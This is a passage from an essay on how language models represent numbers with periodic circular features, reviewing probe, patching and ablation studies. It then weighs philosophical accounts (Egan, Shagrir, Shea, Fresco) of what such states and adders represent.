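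The states entering those neurons lay in order of year along a curve, but removing the directions that contained the curve hardly changed the model's performance. A more thorough method, which removed all the information about the year that a linear probe could read from the heads' outputs, reduced the difference only to 64.7 points. The circuit also became active when the sentence gave the year a war ended and asked for the year it started, and GPT-2 wrongly predicted later years. Hanna and colleagues placed the mechanism somewhere between memorised answers and a general ability to compare numbers.

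Later work found that a larger model does use ordered states. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The states for the numbers lay on a curved shape, but one straight direction was enough to control the comparison. An attention head copies the first number's size to the position of the second, where the two sizes lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Neurons in two layers then compare the sizes, first within limited ranges of numbers and then overall, and twelve neurons do most of the comparing.

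Patching confirmed that the direction matters. In one example, the model compares 3 and 10, but its state for 3 is replaced with the state for 60. The model then answers 3, because the patch makes the first number count as the larger and the model copies that number from the prompt, where it is still 3. The output follows the order of the two numbers, a property that remainders lack. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to comparison and allow that addition may rely on the curved structure.

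These experiments compare numbers that appear in the prompt, and a sum the model has computed might behave differently. One could test this by copying Llama's layer-18 state for "six months after August" into a prompt asking whether a number is greater than 50. If later layers treat the state as 14, the model should answer no. If the calendar state doesn't specify the hundreds digit, as the echo suggests, the model might sometimes answer yes, as though the number were 114.

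## Testing whether the periods stand for parity and last digit

When Llama-3.1-8B adds 9 and 8, its state for the sum is at the position for odd numbers on a circle of period 2, for 2 on a circle of period 5, and for 7 on a circle of period 10. Patching this whole state from one prompt into another changes all these positions together, so it can't show whether any of them represents something by itself.

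When Kantamneni and Tegmark found the waves in GPT-J, they noted that the units digit repeats every ten numbers and that properties such as evenness could be useful for some tasks. This suggests that each circle has its own content, with the period-2 circle representing whether a number is even and the period-10 circle representing its last digit. Goodfire instead describes the circles as a group that represents a single number. On that reading, the position on the period-2 circle is only part of the code for 17. A circle could be like the 8 in the numeral 38, which stands for eight units by itself, or like the upper loop of that 8, which stands for nothing.

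Evidence that the circles together represent 17 doesn't settle whether individual circles stand for parity or last digit. Goodfire compares the code to a residue number system, which writes a number as a list of remainders. With the divisors 5 and 7, for example, 17 becomes the pair (2, 3). The pair represents 17, but the 2 also represents the remainder when 17 is divided by 5, and the 3 represents the remainder when it is divided by 7.

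If a circle represents its own property, such as parity or last digit, a probe should be able to read that property from the state. Changing only that circle should change the property, and some task should use that circle without the others. The evidence is strongest for the first prediction and weakest for the third.

### Reading a remainder from the state

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues) proves a theorem relating spikes in the frequency spectrum to remainders. Suppose the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 are grouped by the numbers' remainders modulo T and averaged within each group. The combined strength of all waves that repeat every T steps is exactly proportional to how far apart these averages are. If the strength is zero, the averages coincide and a linear probe for the remainder can't do better than guessing. But for any strength, however great, there are embeddings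 with that strength on which no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing.

Their proof constructs such embeddings, and parity gives the simplest case. If 0 and 1 are at the points 0 and 1 on a line, 2 and 3 at 10 and 11, 4 and 5 at 20 and 21, and so on, the odd numbers are on average exactly 1 above the even numbers, which produces a wave of period 2. But a linear probe can only cut the line at one point, and even and odd numbers alternate along it, so for 1,000 numbers the best cut sorts 50.1% correctly. If consecutive pairs are 0.001 apart instead of 10, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.499 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.499, so one cut separates them perfectly. The wave of period 2 is equally strong in both cases.

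The half of the theorem about zero strength holds for logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues used for their main probes, because the best fit ignores position when the two groups have the same average and the same size. It can fail for other linear classifiers. Suppose three even numbers are at −1, −1 and 2 and three odd numbers are at 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are 0, but a cut at 0 sorts four of the six correctly.

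They then tested networks of roughly 230 to 320 million parameters, trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives the probes' scores, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Gated DeltaNet is a newer kind of recurrent network than an LSTM. Residual connections let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it.

| What the probe reads from | Parity | Remainder modulo 10 |
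|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| LSTM | about 0 | about 0 |
| How often each number occurs in the text | about 0 | about 0 |

All the spectra have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, including the one in the last row, which comes from word counts alone, without a network. The LSTM's waves of period 10 are stronger than the transformer's, but its embeddings for numbers with the same remainder vary so much, and in such unfavourable directions, that the groups overlap. A measure of how well the groups separate was about a hundred times smaller for the LSTM than for the transformer.

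Fu and colleagues list Nanda and colleagues' study of addition modulo 113 among those that inferred modular structure from spectra. That seems a little harsh, because Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation and measured how much worse the network performed. The warning about such inferences matters more for language models, where the evidence has often consisted of spectra and plots.

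A linear probe can recover a remainder without using the circle of the same period. For example, it can find the last digit of 17 by adding up the matches on the circles of periods 2 and 5, because 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. Parity is a stricter test. Even and odd numbers alternate around a period-10 circle, so no straight line separates them, and the probe needs a component that repeats every two numbers.

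The transformer scored only 63.5 for remainders modulo 5, lower than its score modulo 10, although the remainder modulo 10 determines the one modulo 5. On a period-10 circle, 2 and 7 are directly opposite each other, so a linear probe can't easily put them in one group. The modulo 5 probe therefore has to rely on the waves with period 5 and its fractions, while the modulo 10 probe can combine these with all the others.

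The researchers also varied the training to find the source of readable remainders. When they limited the transformer's attention so that no number could influence the processing of another, the network never had two numbers to add, but it still scored 86 for parity and 45 for remainders modulo 10. The information must have come from the words around each number. Replacing the numbers in each document with a run of numbers from other documents reduced the modulo-10 score from 85 to 29. When the researchers drew every number at random according to its overall frequency, the score fell to chance, though the spikes remained. So a model doesn't need to learn addition to acquire a readable parity component, which somewhat supports the view that parity has a content of its own.

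A high score is weak evidence of what a representation stands for, however, because probes can also recover remainders that can't be read off any single digit. In the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, the score was 84 for remainders modulo 7 and 92 for remainders modulo 9. In Llama-3-8B, it was 99.8 for remainders modulo 3. Feucht and colleagues tried every period up to 150 in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, at the layer where it adds, and the periods they could reliably recover were all divisors of 100. The remainder modulo 3 therefore appears to be available in the embeddings without being part of how the model represents sums.

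### Periods in other number bases

If the period-2 circle represented evenness because evenness is an important property of numbers, it should appear whatever base the numbers are written in. Fu and colleagues trained networks from scratch on six-digit addition in base 10, base 15 and base 16. Probes read remainders perfectly modulo 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance.

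Their explanation is that 10 is 2 × 5 and 15 is 3 × 5, so a network can use the Chinese Remainder Theorem to split addition of the last digit into two smaller, independent additions. It can't do this in base 16, because 16 is not a product of two smaller numbers with no common factor.

This explanation is incomplete, because parity adds independently in base 16 too. The parities of two numbers determine the parity of their sum, and the last digit of a base-16 numeral shows whether the number is even. A network could therefore have learned a period-2 component in base 16, but the probes didn't detect one. In base 10, a period-2 component and a period-5 component together determine the last digit. In base 16, a period-2 component would give only part of the last digit, and no second, independent remainder could supply the rest. The period-2 circle therefore seems to appear where another independent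 remainder can complete the last digit, which fits the view that it is part of a larger code.

These networks were trained only on sums, so the result is little evidence of what a model might learn about evenness from text. It also doesn't extend directly to tasks such as dividing people into pairs, where evenness matters in any notation.

### Changing one digit or one circle

Amit Levy and Mor Geva make the most direct attempt to change one part alone in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They first looked at errors in addition. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, an answer such as 633 or 823 was more likely than 831 or 834. Over sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit of the answer. This would be surprising if the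 model stored the total only as a length, since small errors in a length produce answers close to the right one.

They then trained a separate circular probe for each digit, placing the ten possible digits evenly around a circle. To change the tens digit of 375, they moved the model's state to the opposite side of the tens circle, which should turn the 7 into a 2 and the number into 325. They did this at the third layer for every prompt from "0 + 0 =" to "999 + 0 =" and checked whether only the intended digit of the model's answer changed.

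| Digit changed | Exactly the intended number | Intended number or close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

"Close" includes answers where the digit changed but missed its target by one. Replacing the number with a random one would give the intended result 0.1% of the time, and a comparable intervention along a straight line did so in less than 1% of cases. So the digit circles do affect the answer, each mainly through its own digit. But the intervention failed to produce the exact change in at least 85% of cases, even though Levy and Geva enlarged the altered component by a factor of 19. They suggest that the model may hold other representations of the number, or that some information had already moved on before the third layer.

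One such representation could be the parity circle, though it can't be the main reason for the failures. Changing the units digit by 5 always flips a number's parity, but an intervention on the units circle might not move a separate period-2 circle. The unchanged parity would then favour digits one away from the target. However, changing the tens digit by 5 adds or subtracts 50, which leaves parity alone, and that intervention did slightly worse.

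For sums, the separate parts are easier to see in the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified at layer 18 fall into groups, each active with one of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes its output onto the circle of the same period, in directions perpendicular to those of the other groups. For 18 + 4, the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow that points roughly to 2 on their circle, and the period-20 neurons' arrow points to 2 on theirs. Switching off the 28 neurons lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. The layer has more than ten thousand neurons, and switching off all the others lowered accuracy only to 86%.

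Only two of these neurons have period 2. One is active when an even and an odd number are added, and the other only when both numbers are even. Neither corresponds exactly to "the sum is even", because two odd numbers also have an even sum. The parity of the sum appears only in their combined output. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two neurons, the model gave less probability to the right answer and more to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, such as 13 and 15 when the right answer was 14.

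This is the best evidence that one circle makes its own contribution. It doesn't show that the circle represents parity, because losing any part of a code that separates 14 from its neighbours would also make those neighbours more likely.

The other intervention rotated all the circles together to the positions for a chosen sum. For example, the sum for "four months after March" is 7, which gives July. When Feucht and colleagues set the circles to 6, the model should answer June instead. On average this worked for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, even though the directions came from probes trained only on addition. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the results varied a lot between prompts. The intervention worked for most targets with "seven months after January" and largely failed with "three months after January". Goodfire calls its own account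 of the mechanism "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

Levy and Geva rotated one digit's circle at a time, but in the state for a number in the prompt. Feucht and colleagues describe no test that rotates just one circle of the sum, such as the one of period 2. Rotating only that circle would create a state that fits no number, such as one for an odd number that ends in 4. The circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 have 100 combinations of positions, and only ten of them belong to actual numbers. Suppose the sum is 14 and a later layer scores each candidate answer by how well it matches all six circles, weighted equally. After the rotation, 14 would score 4.00 and both 13 and 15 would score 5.06, so the model should switch to 13 or 15. If the period-2 circle represents parity, we would also expect the model to switch to an answer of the other parity, so the two readings are very hard to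 tell apart as long as the output is a number.

### Tasks that need only one part of the code

A question whose answer is "even" or "odd" would be more informative. When Kantamneni and Tegmark asked GPT-J for *a* modulo 2, the fitted helix did as well as the whole state. But that helix included all four circles and the line, so the result can't show that GPT-J used the period-2 circle alone. It is also weak evidence that GPT-J used circles at all, since the polynomial fit did nearly as well.

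The case for separate use may be stronger for the last digit. Successor heads are attention heads that step from an item in an ordered series to the next one, as in counting. According to Levy and Geva, *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found remainders modulo 10 to be especially important in the first layer's states but did not look beyond the units digit. Counting is a natural use for the last digit, since any numeral ending in 7 is followed by one ending in 8.

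Weekday questions come close to being another case. Feucht and colleagues could steer the sums in those questions to targets from 0 to 6 by moving only the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, which together carry just the remainder modulo 10. The task therefore seems to depend mostly on part of the code, but that part is three circles acting together rather than one. The model's accuracy on longer weekday sums also implies that later layers receive some information about the tens.

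A cleaner experiment would be to ask Llama whether 6 + 8 is even or odd and move only the period-2 circle to the odd position. If the answer changed to "odd", later layers would be using that circle for parity. If it didn't, one could move the period-10 circle from 4 to 7 and leave the period-2 circle alone, to see whether the model takes parity from the last digit. The experiment assumes that the model can answer such questions reliably and with the same state that it uses for sums, which is uncertain because it does poorly on explicit questions with "mod" in them.

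### Whether the small circles only sharpen the large ones

The period-100 circle alone could identify every number from 0 to 99 if its angles were exact, so the smaller circles may exist only to correct its errors. Goodfire suggests this explanation but calls the question open. Feucht and colleagues also give it, crediting a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues. They think the experiment with the two parity neurons supports it because, they say, the model's predictions become blurred without those neurons.

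Suppose again that each candidate answer gets a score for how well it matches the sum on six equally weighted circles, with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The right answer scores 6. The table gives its lead over some wrong answers, first with all six circles and then with one missing.

| Distance of the wrong answer | All six circles | Without period 2 | Without period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 0.94 | 2.25 |
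| 2 | 2.73 | 2.73 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 5.62 | 3.62 | 3.81 |
| 5 | 5.24 | 3.24 | 5.24 |
| 10 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.88 |

Without the period-2 circle, the correct answer still scores highest, but its lead over its immediate neighbours drops by about two thirds. Its lead over answers 3 or 5 away remains large. This matches what happened when Feucht and colleagues switched off the parity neurons. The real circles don't have equal weights. In GPT-J, the circles with longer periods are larger, which spreads neighbouring numbers further apart, but the period-100 circle would have to be almost ten times as large as the period-10 circle to separate neighbours equally well.

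So the sharpening explanation accounts for the ablation without assuming that any part of the model represents parity, but some part still might. On an ordinary clock, the hour hand alone determines the time, since at half past three it is midway between 3 and 4. People added a minute hand because the hour hand is hard to read precisely. The minute hand still represents minutes past the hour, and people use it alone to check whether it is time for a lesson that starts on the hour. Sharpening explains why the extra hand is useful, but whether it represents something of its own depends on how people use it.

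There is no evidence that the period-2 circle has a use separate from choosing between numbers, which is what the parity neurons do when they affect the choice between 13, 14 and 15. The other evidence on whether the circle stands for parity is mixed. Sharpening doesn't specifically require period 2, since any circle on which neighbours are far apart would do. On a circle of period 3, 17 is 120 degrees from both 16 and 18. The base-16 networks may have used other fast-turning circles, as the network at modulus 113 does, which suggests that parity is a by-product of writing numbers in base 10. But the transformer that never processed two numbers together still learned a readable parity, and sharpening of sums can't explain that. It might have needed to distinguish a number from its neighbours for some other reason, or the words around even and odd numbers may differ enough for parity to be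 worth learning directly.

On balance, the joint reading explains more of the addition results. The parity reading remains possible for tasks in which parity is the answer, and the same circle could have one role in addition and another in those tasks.

### What a circle of period 5 could represent

The idea that each circle has its own content is least natural for the period-5 circle. "Even" and "ends in 7" are ordinary descriptions, but there is no common word for the numbers 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on, which share a position on this circle. Of its five positions, only the one for multiples of five has a familiar meaning.

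A model could represent a property that people have no use for, so the lack of a word for it isn't a strong objection. The position could represent the remainder on division by 5, where a remainder of 2, for example, means the last digit is 2 or 7. Neurons in Llama appear to work with such remainders. One period-5 neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. It would be active for both six and eleven hours after 15:00. Together, the six neurons in this group produce a position that follows the sum modulo 5.

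The calculation above suggests a role for this circle that doesn't depend on giving it a name. Without period 5, the right answer leads the answers two away, which have the same parity, by only 0.92. The period-2 circle therefore separates a number from its immediate neighbours, and the period-5 circle separates it from the next ones along. If this is right, switching off the period-5 neurons in Llama should push probability towards 12 and 16 when the answer is 14. This would be easy to test, and confirming it would show that the two small circles play matching roles in one code. If probability instead spread evenly over many answers, the circle's role would be harder to explain this way.

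The base-15 results also make it difficult to tell whether the period-5 circle appears because 5 is a factor of the base or because fives matter in themselves. The networks trained in base 10 and base 15 both learned readable remainders modulo 5, and 5 divides both bases. A code built from the base's factors would produce this result even if fives had no special importance.

### The remainder and the last digit

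Saying that the period-10 circle represents "the last digit" conflates two properties. The remainder modulo 10 is a property of the number itself, so seventeen leaves a remainder of 7 whether it is written as 17, as XVII or as a row of seventeen strokes. The last digit depends on how the number is written. Seventeen is 17 in base 10, 12 in base 15 and 10001 in binary, so its last digit is 7, 2 or 1 respectively. The two properties always agree if a model is given only decimal numerals.

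They also agree only for the last digit. On a circle of tens digits, 30 and 39 would share a position, and 40 would be 36 degrees away. On the helix's period-100 circle, 39 and 40 are 3.6 degrees apart, and 30 is further away. Levy and Geva's probes for tens digits succeed, but this doesn't show that the model has a circle of tens digits. Turning a perfect period-100 circle back by 4.5 numbers and rounding to the nearest multiple of 10 always gives the tens digit, and a probe could learn that rotation from examples.

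A probe's result can also depend on how the model splits numerals into tokens. Mistral 7B has one token per digit, so when Levy and Geva read the last digit of a number from its state at the final token, they were to some extent reading which symbol the model had just received. In Llama 3 8B, each number up to 999 is a single token, and nothing in the token shows that 17 ends in 7, so the model has to learn that from how the number is used in text. The probes worked best in base 10 for both models, recovering all the digits for 91% of new numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over the layers from the third onwards. In most other bases they rarely got more than 20% right.

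These results show that the model's code follows the base of the numerals people write, but not that the code is about numerals. People's thinking about quantities follows the decimal system too. For example, people round prices to the nearest ten, but a price is still an amount of money, not a string of symbols.

In one test, Levy and Geva applied probes they had trained on numerals to the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B. At the best layer, the probes identified 68.6% of the numbers correctly. The states for "seventeen" and "17" therefore have something in common, although the two inputs share no symbols. This favours the view that the model represents the number rather than the numeral, but not decisively, because English number words are also decimal. "Thirty-seven" contains the word for its last digit, so the model could be representing the ending of a numeral in both cases.

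The calendar questions separate the two properties further. In "six months after August", neither August nor the answer is a numeral, and the model never writes the intermediate sum 14. Feucht and colleagues could still change the answer by rotating circles they had found using ordinary sums, including the one of period 10. If the position for 4 on that circle represented the last digit of a written number, there would be no written number here for it to belong to. The model might work with an imagined numeral, as a person might picture "14" while doing the sum, but at least for these questions, that numeral would do everything that a representation of the number would do.

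A harder test would use numerals whose last symbol doesn't match the number's remainder mod 10. Seventeen can be written as XVII in Roman numerals or, if the prompt explains the notation, as 12 in base 15. If the period-10 circle represents the remainder, both numerals should lead to the position for 7. If it represents the last written digit, the base-15 numeral should lead to the position for 2.

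## Choosing between readings that fit the same circuit

Whether a position on the period-10 circle represents a remainder depends partly on what makes any state represent anything, and philosophers disagree about that. Their accounts can give different verdicts even when nobody disputes how a circuit works. Four cases bring out the differences:

- Nanda and colleagues' network adds modulo 113, and its training examples included many sums that wrap around.
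- One of Fu and colleagues' networks learned to add numbers with a single token each, and also solved problems it hadn't seen. No sum in its data went above 999.
- Llama-3.1-8B has a state at layer 18 for the sum in a month question, such as 14 for six months after August.
- An 8-bit hardware adder drops the carry out of its last column, so it gives 44 for 200 + 100.

### Matching a structure

The simplest account is that states represent whatever structure they match. Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, describes a version for devices that add. On this version, a device computes addition if its physical states can be mapped to numbers so that entering the state for n and then the state for m causes it to enter the state for n + m. This condition already excludes the pebbles that nothing combines. Egan still thinks that such mappings are too easy to find for one alone to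 determine what a state is about.

If matching the network's sum states is enough for a structure to be represented, the network with modulus 113 represents other structures besides the remainders. The rotations of a regular polygon with 113 corners match those states exactly as well as the remainders do. Turning the polygon by 5 corners and then by 7 has the same effect as turning it by 12, and turning it by 100 and then by 50 has the same effect as turning it by 37. The powers of 4 under multiplication modulo 227, of which there are also 113, match equally well. For example, 4⁵ leaves a remainder of 116 and 4⁷ leaves 40, and the product of 116 and 40 leaves 100, the same remainder as 4¹².

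A defender can reply that this surplus is harmless. Dedekind held that what matters about numbers is how they are related, and on that view the rotations of the polygon and the remainders are the same structure.

The reply doesn't help with the network that learned sums up to 999. Ordinary addition and addition modulo 1111 are different structures, but a comparison restricted to the network's training pairs can't distinguish them from each other or from addition modulo any other number from 1000 upwards. Llama's month sums, which run from 2 to 36, match the integers and the remainders modulo 100 equally well.

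The adder's results fit modular addition best. They match addition modulo 256 on all 65,536 pairs of inputs, signed addition on 49,152 (three quarters), and ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 255 on 32,896 (about half). But choosing the modular reading on this basis is questionable, because the result would be the same in a machine that counts money, where the adder is used for ordinary addition.

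### Matching a structure and using the match

A network may also have a structure that it doesn't use. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a possible example in Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes can read the state of every square from the model's internal activity. When Beckmann and Queloz plotted the directions the probes had found, the board's rows and columns appeared, with neighbouring squares next to each other. They acknowledge they haven't shown that the model relies on this layout. Li and colleagues had found traces of the board's shape even with probes trained on random projections of the moves, so part of the resemblance may come from the probing method.

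To deal with such cases, the philosopher Nicholas Shea adds the condition that a match counts only if the system uses it to do its task. His main example, discussed in *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity* (2021), is the rat's sense of place. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region, represent particular locations. On Shea's view, these cells form a map because the way they become active together varies with the distances and directions between the locations. The cells aren't laid out in the brain like the locations, and such a layout would not be enough by itself to make them a map.

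For the network trained on addition modulo 113, this condition clearly favors modular arithmetic over the natural numbers. When the network scores candidate answers, it uses the relations that the sum states have as remainders, including the wraparound, and doesn't use the order from 0 to 112. The condition doesn't rule out the reading in which the states represent turns of a polygon, because the scoring uses the same relations under either reading.

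Llama's errors on month questions favour the integer reading for sums from 2 to 36. These questions are harder to interpret because the sums 9 and 21 both lead to September, so one could argue that a month question never uses the difference between them. But if the step from sum to month received the same input for 9 and 21, it should do equally well on both, and the model made mistakes only when the sum went past December. The hundreds digit is still unsettled.

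What the adder represents depends on what engineers connect to it, such as a second adder that takes the dropped carry or a unit that compares signed numbers. If nothing read its output, the adder would not represent anything.

This dependence on neighbours leads to a regress if the parts that read a state need an interpretation too. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) raise this problem in *The indeterminacy of computation* and offer two solutions. The neighbouring parts may not compute anything, and so need no interpretation. If they do, we may only be able to say what the circuit computes given what its neighbours compute. The problem is easier to resolve for language models than for the small networks, because language models output words such as "February", which have a meaning for the people who read them.

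### What the state was kept for

Another tradition, in which Beckmann and Queloz include Ruth Millikan among others, ties a state's content to past selection. For a network, a state's content would be whatever explains why training kept that state.

Giving the right answers does not fully explain why training kept the clock circuit, even in the network trained on addition modulo 113. Early in training, the network had already memorised the correct answers to its training pairs. Training also penalised large weights, which is called weight decay. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, the clock circuit formed while the memorised answers were still there, and weight decay then removed those answers. Both mechanisms gave the same answers on the training pairs, but the clock circuit survived because it produced them with smaller weights. It could do so because one procedure covers all the pairs, so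 the explanation has to mention the structure of modular addition.

This reasoning fails for the network that learned sums up to 999. Suppose one program lists all the pairs with sums up to 999 and writes the ordinary sum next to each, while another lists the same pairs with the sum modulo 1111. The two files are identical, so training on either with the same starting weights and settings produces identical networks. If the data determine the function, there is no reason to prefer either arithmetic. If the program that wrote the data determines it, two identical networks represent different things.

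A defender of the historical account could accept the second option and say that the two networks differ the way a genuine banknote differs from a perfect counterfeit. But then the difference would not help explain how either network gets its answers.

Egan mentions a well-known problem of the same kind, about a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies. The frog's visual state could represent flies, food, or small dark moving things, and no natural relation between the state and the world picks out one of these. One can answer that the state represents food, because the frog's ancestors survived by catching food. No similar answer works for the network, because its loss depended only on the answer tokens, and ordinary addition and addition modulo 1111 predict the same tokens. Kripke's argument about a person's past additions has the same form.

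For Llama, we can guess the history from what the neurons do now. Feucht and colleagues found that the same 28 neurons matter for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Keeping 9 and 21 apart doesn't help to name the right month, but it does help with plain sums, so a history of adding integers explains the state better than a history of naming months. The months are still evidence against reading 14 as 114, because 114 would give June instead of February.

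The adder has no training history. Its function comes from the engineers who designed it, and they commonly intend one adder to add both signed and unsigned numbers. On this account it could have two functions, and the same result could be right for one and wrong for the other.

Egan thinks that accounts of this type are "non-starters" for mathematical content, because it is hard to see what natural relation could connect a physical structure to numbers and to nothing else. She allows that selection can produce the mechanism itself. A defender might answer that numbers don't have to cause anything. History only has to determine which outputs count as successes, and a rule of addition can state which ones those are. This answer seems good enough at 113, where the training data contain wraparounds, but it does not break the tie at 999.

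### Content that the theorist assigns

Egan distinguishes two kinds of content. Scientists assign mathematical content when they describe a mechanism as computing a mathematical function, treating its inputs as the function's arguments and its outputs as the values. This content is part of the theory. Cognitive content, such as "edge" or "hand", shows how the computation helps the organism do something we recognise, and Egan calls it a gloss.

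One of her examples is a theory that, when people reach for an object, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure are relative to his home port can find his course with the same subtraction, so the mathematical description fits both cases and only the gloss differs.

This fits Llama very well. The same neurons add in all four tasks, so integer addition is the natural mathematical description, and "fourteen months from the start of the year" is a gloss on 14. Egan also holds, in her more recent *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, that a mental state of the same kind could have had a different content or none.

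Egan points out in a note that addition is defined for infinitely many numbers and no device handles them all, so describing a device as an adder involves idealising it. Someone explaining a cash register can therefore say that the 8-bit adder computes ordinary addition and treat the output 44 as an error, while someone explaining unsigned types in C can say that it computes addition modulo 256, which requires no idealisation. Both descriptions are legitimate, and the choice depends on what needs explaining.

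The choice of reading is more constrained for the network that learned sums up to 999. Egan expects a computational theory to predict what a device does in both normal and unfamiliar conditions, so the network's answers to larger sums would be evidence for or against each candidate function.

Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, objects that the causal facts about a device don't determine its mathematical function. His example is a gate with two inputs, whose output voltage is low only if both inputs are low. The gate connects two touch sensors to a mechanical arm. If touch produces a high voltage and the arm moves on a high output, the arm moves when either sensor is touched, and we would explain this by saying that the gate computes OR. If touch produces a low voltage and the arm moves on a low output, the arm moves only when both are touched, and we would say that the gate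 computes AND. Since the gate is the same in both cases, Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent determines which function it computes, and that if content is only a gloss, the computation is partly a gloss too.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the two set-ups differ in how touch affects the voltages and how the arm responds. These are causal facts that we can state without mentioning representation. This seems right for the arm, and it works for the adder as long as the question is which other components receive its output. But the wiring doesn't determine whether 44 is a mistake. This is no objection for Egan, because she holds that a device misrepresents only relative to a task we want to explain.

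Other critics think Egan gives cognitive content too small a role. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, welcomes her distinction but denies that cognitive content is just a gloss. Egan replies in *Explaining Representation* that he often misreads her. Their dispute is mainly about perception, and its outcome doesn't change the mathematical reading of the four cases.

### When the computation itself is indeterminate

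The gate that is both AND and OR suggests, more radically, that there may be no fact about which function a physical system computes. In *Content, Computation and Externalism*, Shagrir argues from the example of a tiny adder. Its two gates receive the same two input voltages, each between 0 and 10. If a voltage above 5 counts as 1 and a lower one as 0, one gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and the other outputs 1 when exactly one of them is. Read together, the outputs form a binary number, so 1 + 1 gives binary 10, which is two.

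Suppose the gates distinguish three ranges: below 2.5 volts, 2.5 to 5, and above 5. If we instead call everything above 2.5 volts "1", both gates give 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Two inputs of 7 volts, which used to give 10, now give 11. Under this labelling the device doesn't add, although it is physically unchanged.

Shagrir argues that a brain or a machine can implement several structures at once, and that cognitive science counts only the one underlying the task under study as the computation. Because we describe tasks by what they are about, such as adding numbers, he concludes that content helps determine the computation. If he is right, we can't infer what a clock circuit represents from its computation, because we would already need to know what it represents to identify the computation.

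Fresco and colleagues give an example closer to clock circuits, a box that adds two voltages. The box adds numbers if the voltages stand for the numbers themselves, and multiplies them if the voltages stand for their logarithms. Nguyen's network has the same ambiguity, since without the token labels one can't tell whether it adds modulo 112 or multiplies modulo 113.

Fresco and colleagues find a biological counterpart in a locust neuron that helps the insect escape from approaching objects. Work by Gabbiani and colleagues indicates that the neuron compresses its inputs roughly as a logarithm would, adds them, and then reverses the compression, so the neuron as a whole multiplies. The middle stage adds or multiplies depending on how one labels its states, and Fresco and colleagues say that the stages around it have "tapped off" multiplication. If the surrounding stages were different, the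 same middle stage could be used for addition. Similarly, the layers after the sum in Llama could tap off 14 in an addition prompt and February in a month question.

Their analysis also applies to modular addition. Exclusive or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, is addition modulo 2. If we swap the labels 0 and 1, the same gate computes logical equivalence, which gives 1 when the inputs are equal. Modulo 113, we can move every label up by one, with 112 becoming 0. The inputs that were 5 and 7 are now 6 and 8, and the output that was 12 is now 13, so the network computes a + b − 1. If we instead double every label modulo 113, the network still adds. Whether it counts as an adding network therefore depends partly on the researchers' labels.

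Fresco and colleagues respond to the objection that this makes every object compute everything. They argue that a system's physical description is a scientific hypothesis about which physical inputs produce which outputs, so we can't choose it freely, and only ways of labelling a correct description count. They also show that some functions are unambiguous. Negation, for example, is still negation when 0 and 1 are swapped.

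They distinguish this indeterminacy from a lack of evidence. For example, tests on larger sums could settle whether the network that learned sums up to 999 wraps around at 1000 or at 1111, but the choice of labels would remain. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science* that even this choice can be rational, because the methods scientists use to confirm physical hypotheses can also single out one computational description.

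### Only the table it was trained on

A minimal reading would avoid these disputes. The network trained with modulus 113 gave the correct sum for every pair in its training set, so perhaps its states represent only those sums. This reading attributes no infinite structure to a finite network, and it may well be correct early in training, before the network generalises.

The view that the network's states represent only its training table becomes harder to defend later in training. The finished network answered nearly all pairs correctly, not just the 3,830 or so in its training set. The table alone leaves 113 possible answers for each of the other 8,940 or so pairs, and the number of ways to fill them in has more than 18,000 digits. If the states represent only the table, it is a remarkable coincidence that the network's answers to the other pairs match modular addition.

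A defender of the minimal answer can say that the mechanism alone explains why the network outputs 17 for 60 + 70: the circuit adds angles, so it gives that output whether or not the network trained on that pair. But explaining why 17 is correct also requires the fact that adding angles follows the same rule as adding remainders. The defender could accept this, in the spirit of Egan, as a theorist's observation about the network and still deny that the states represent it. The minimal answer then remains tenable, but it does not help explain the network's success.

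Beckmann and Queloz take nearly the opposite view. They treat the network as a case of "principled understanding", in which a model stops relying on separate facts and finds the rule that connects them. They contrast this with Ned Block's imaginary machine, which imitates intelligence by looking up answers in an enormous table. Their evidence is that the clock circuit is compact, covers inputs the network never saw, and uses true identities for adding angles. The rule they have in mind is modular, since the circuit reaches the remainder by rotation without first computing the ordinary sum.

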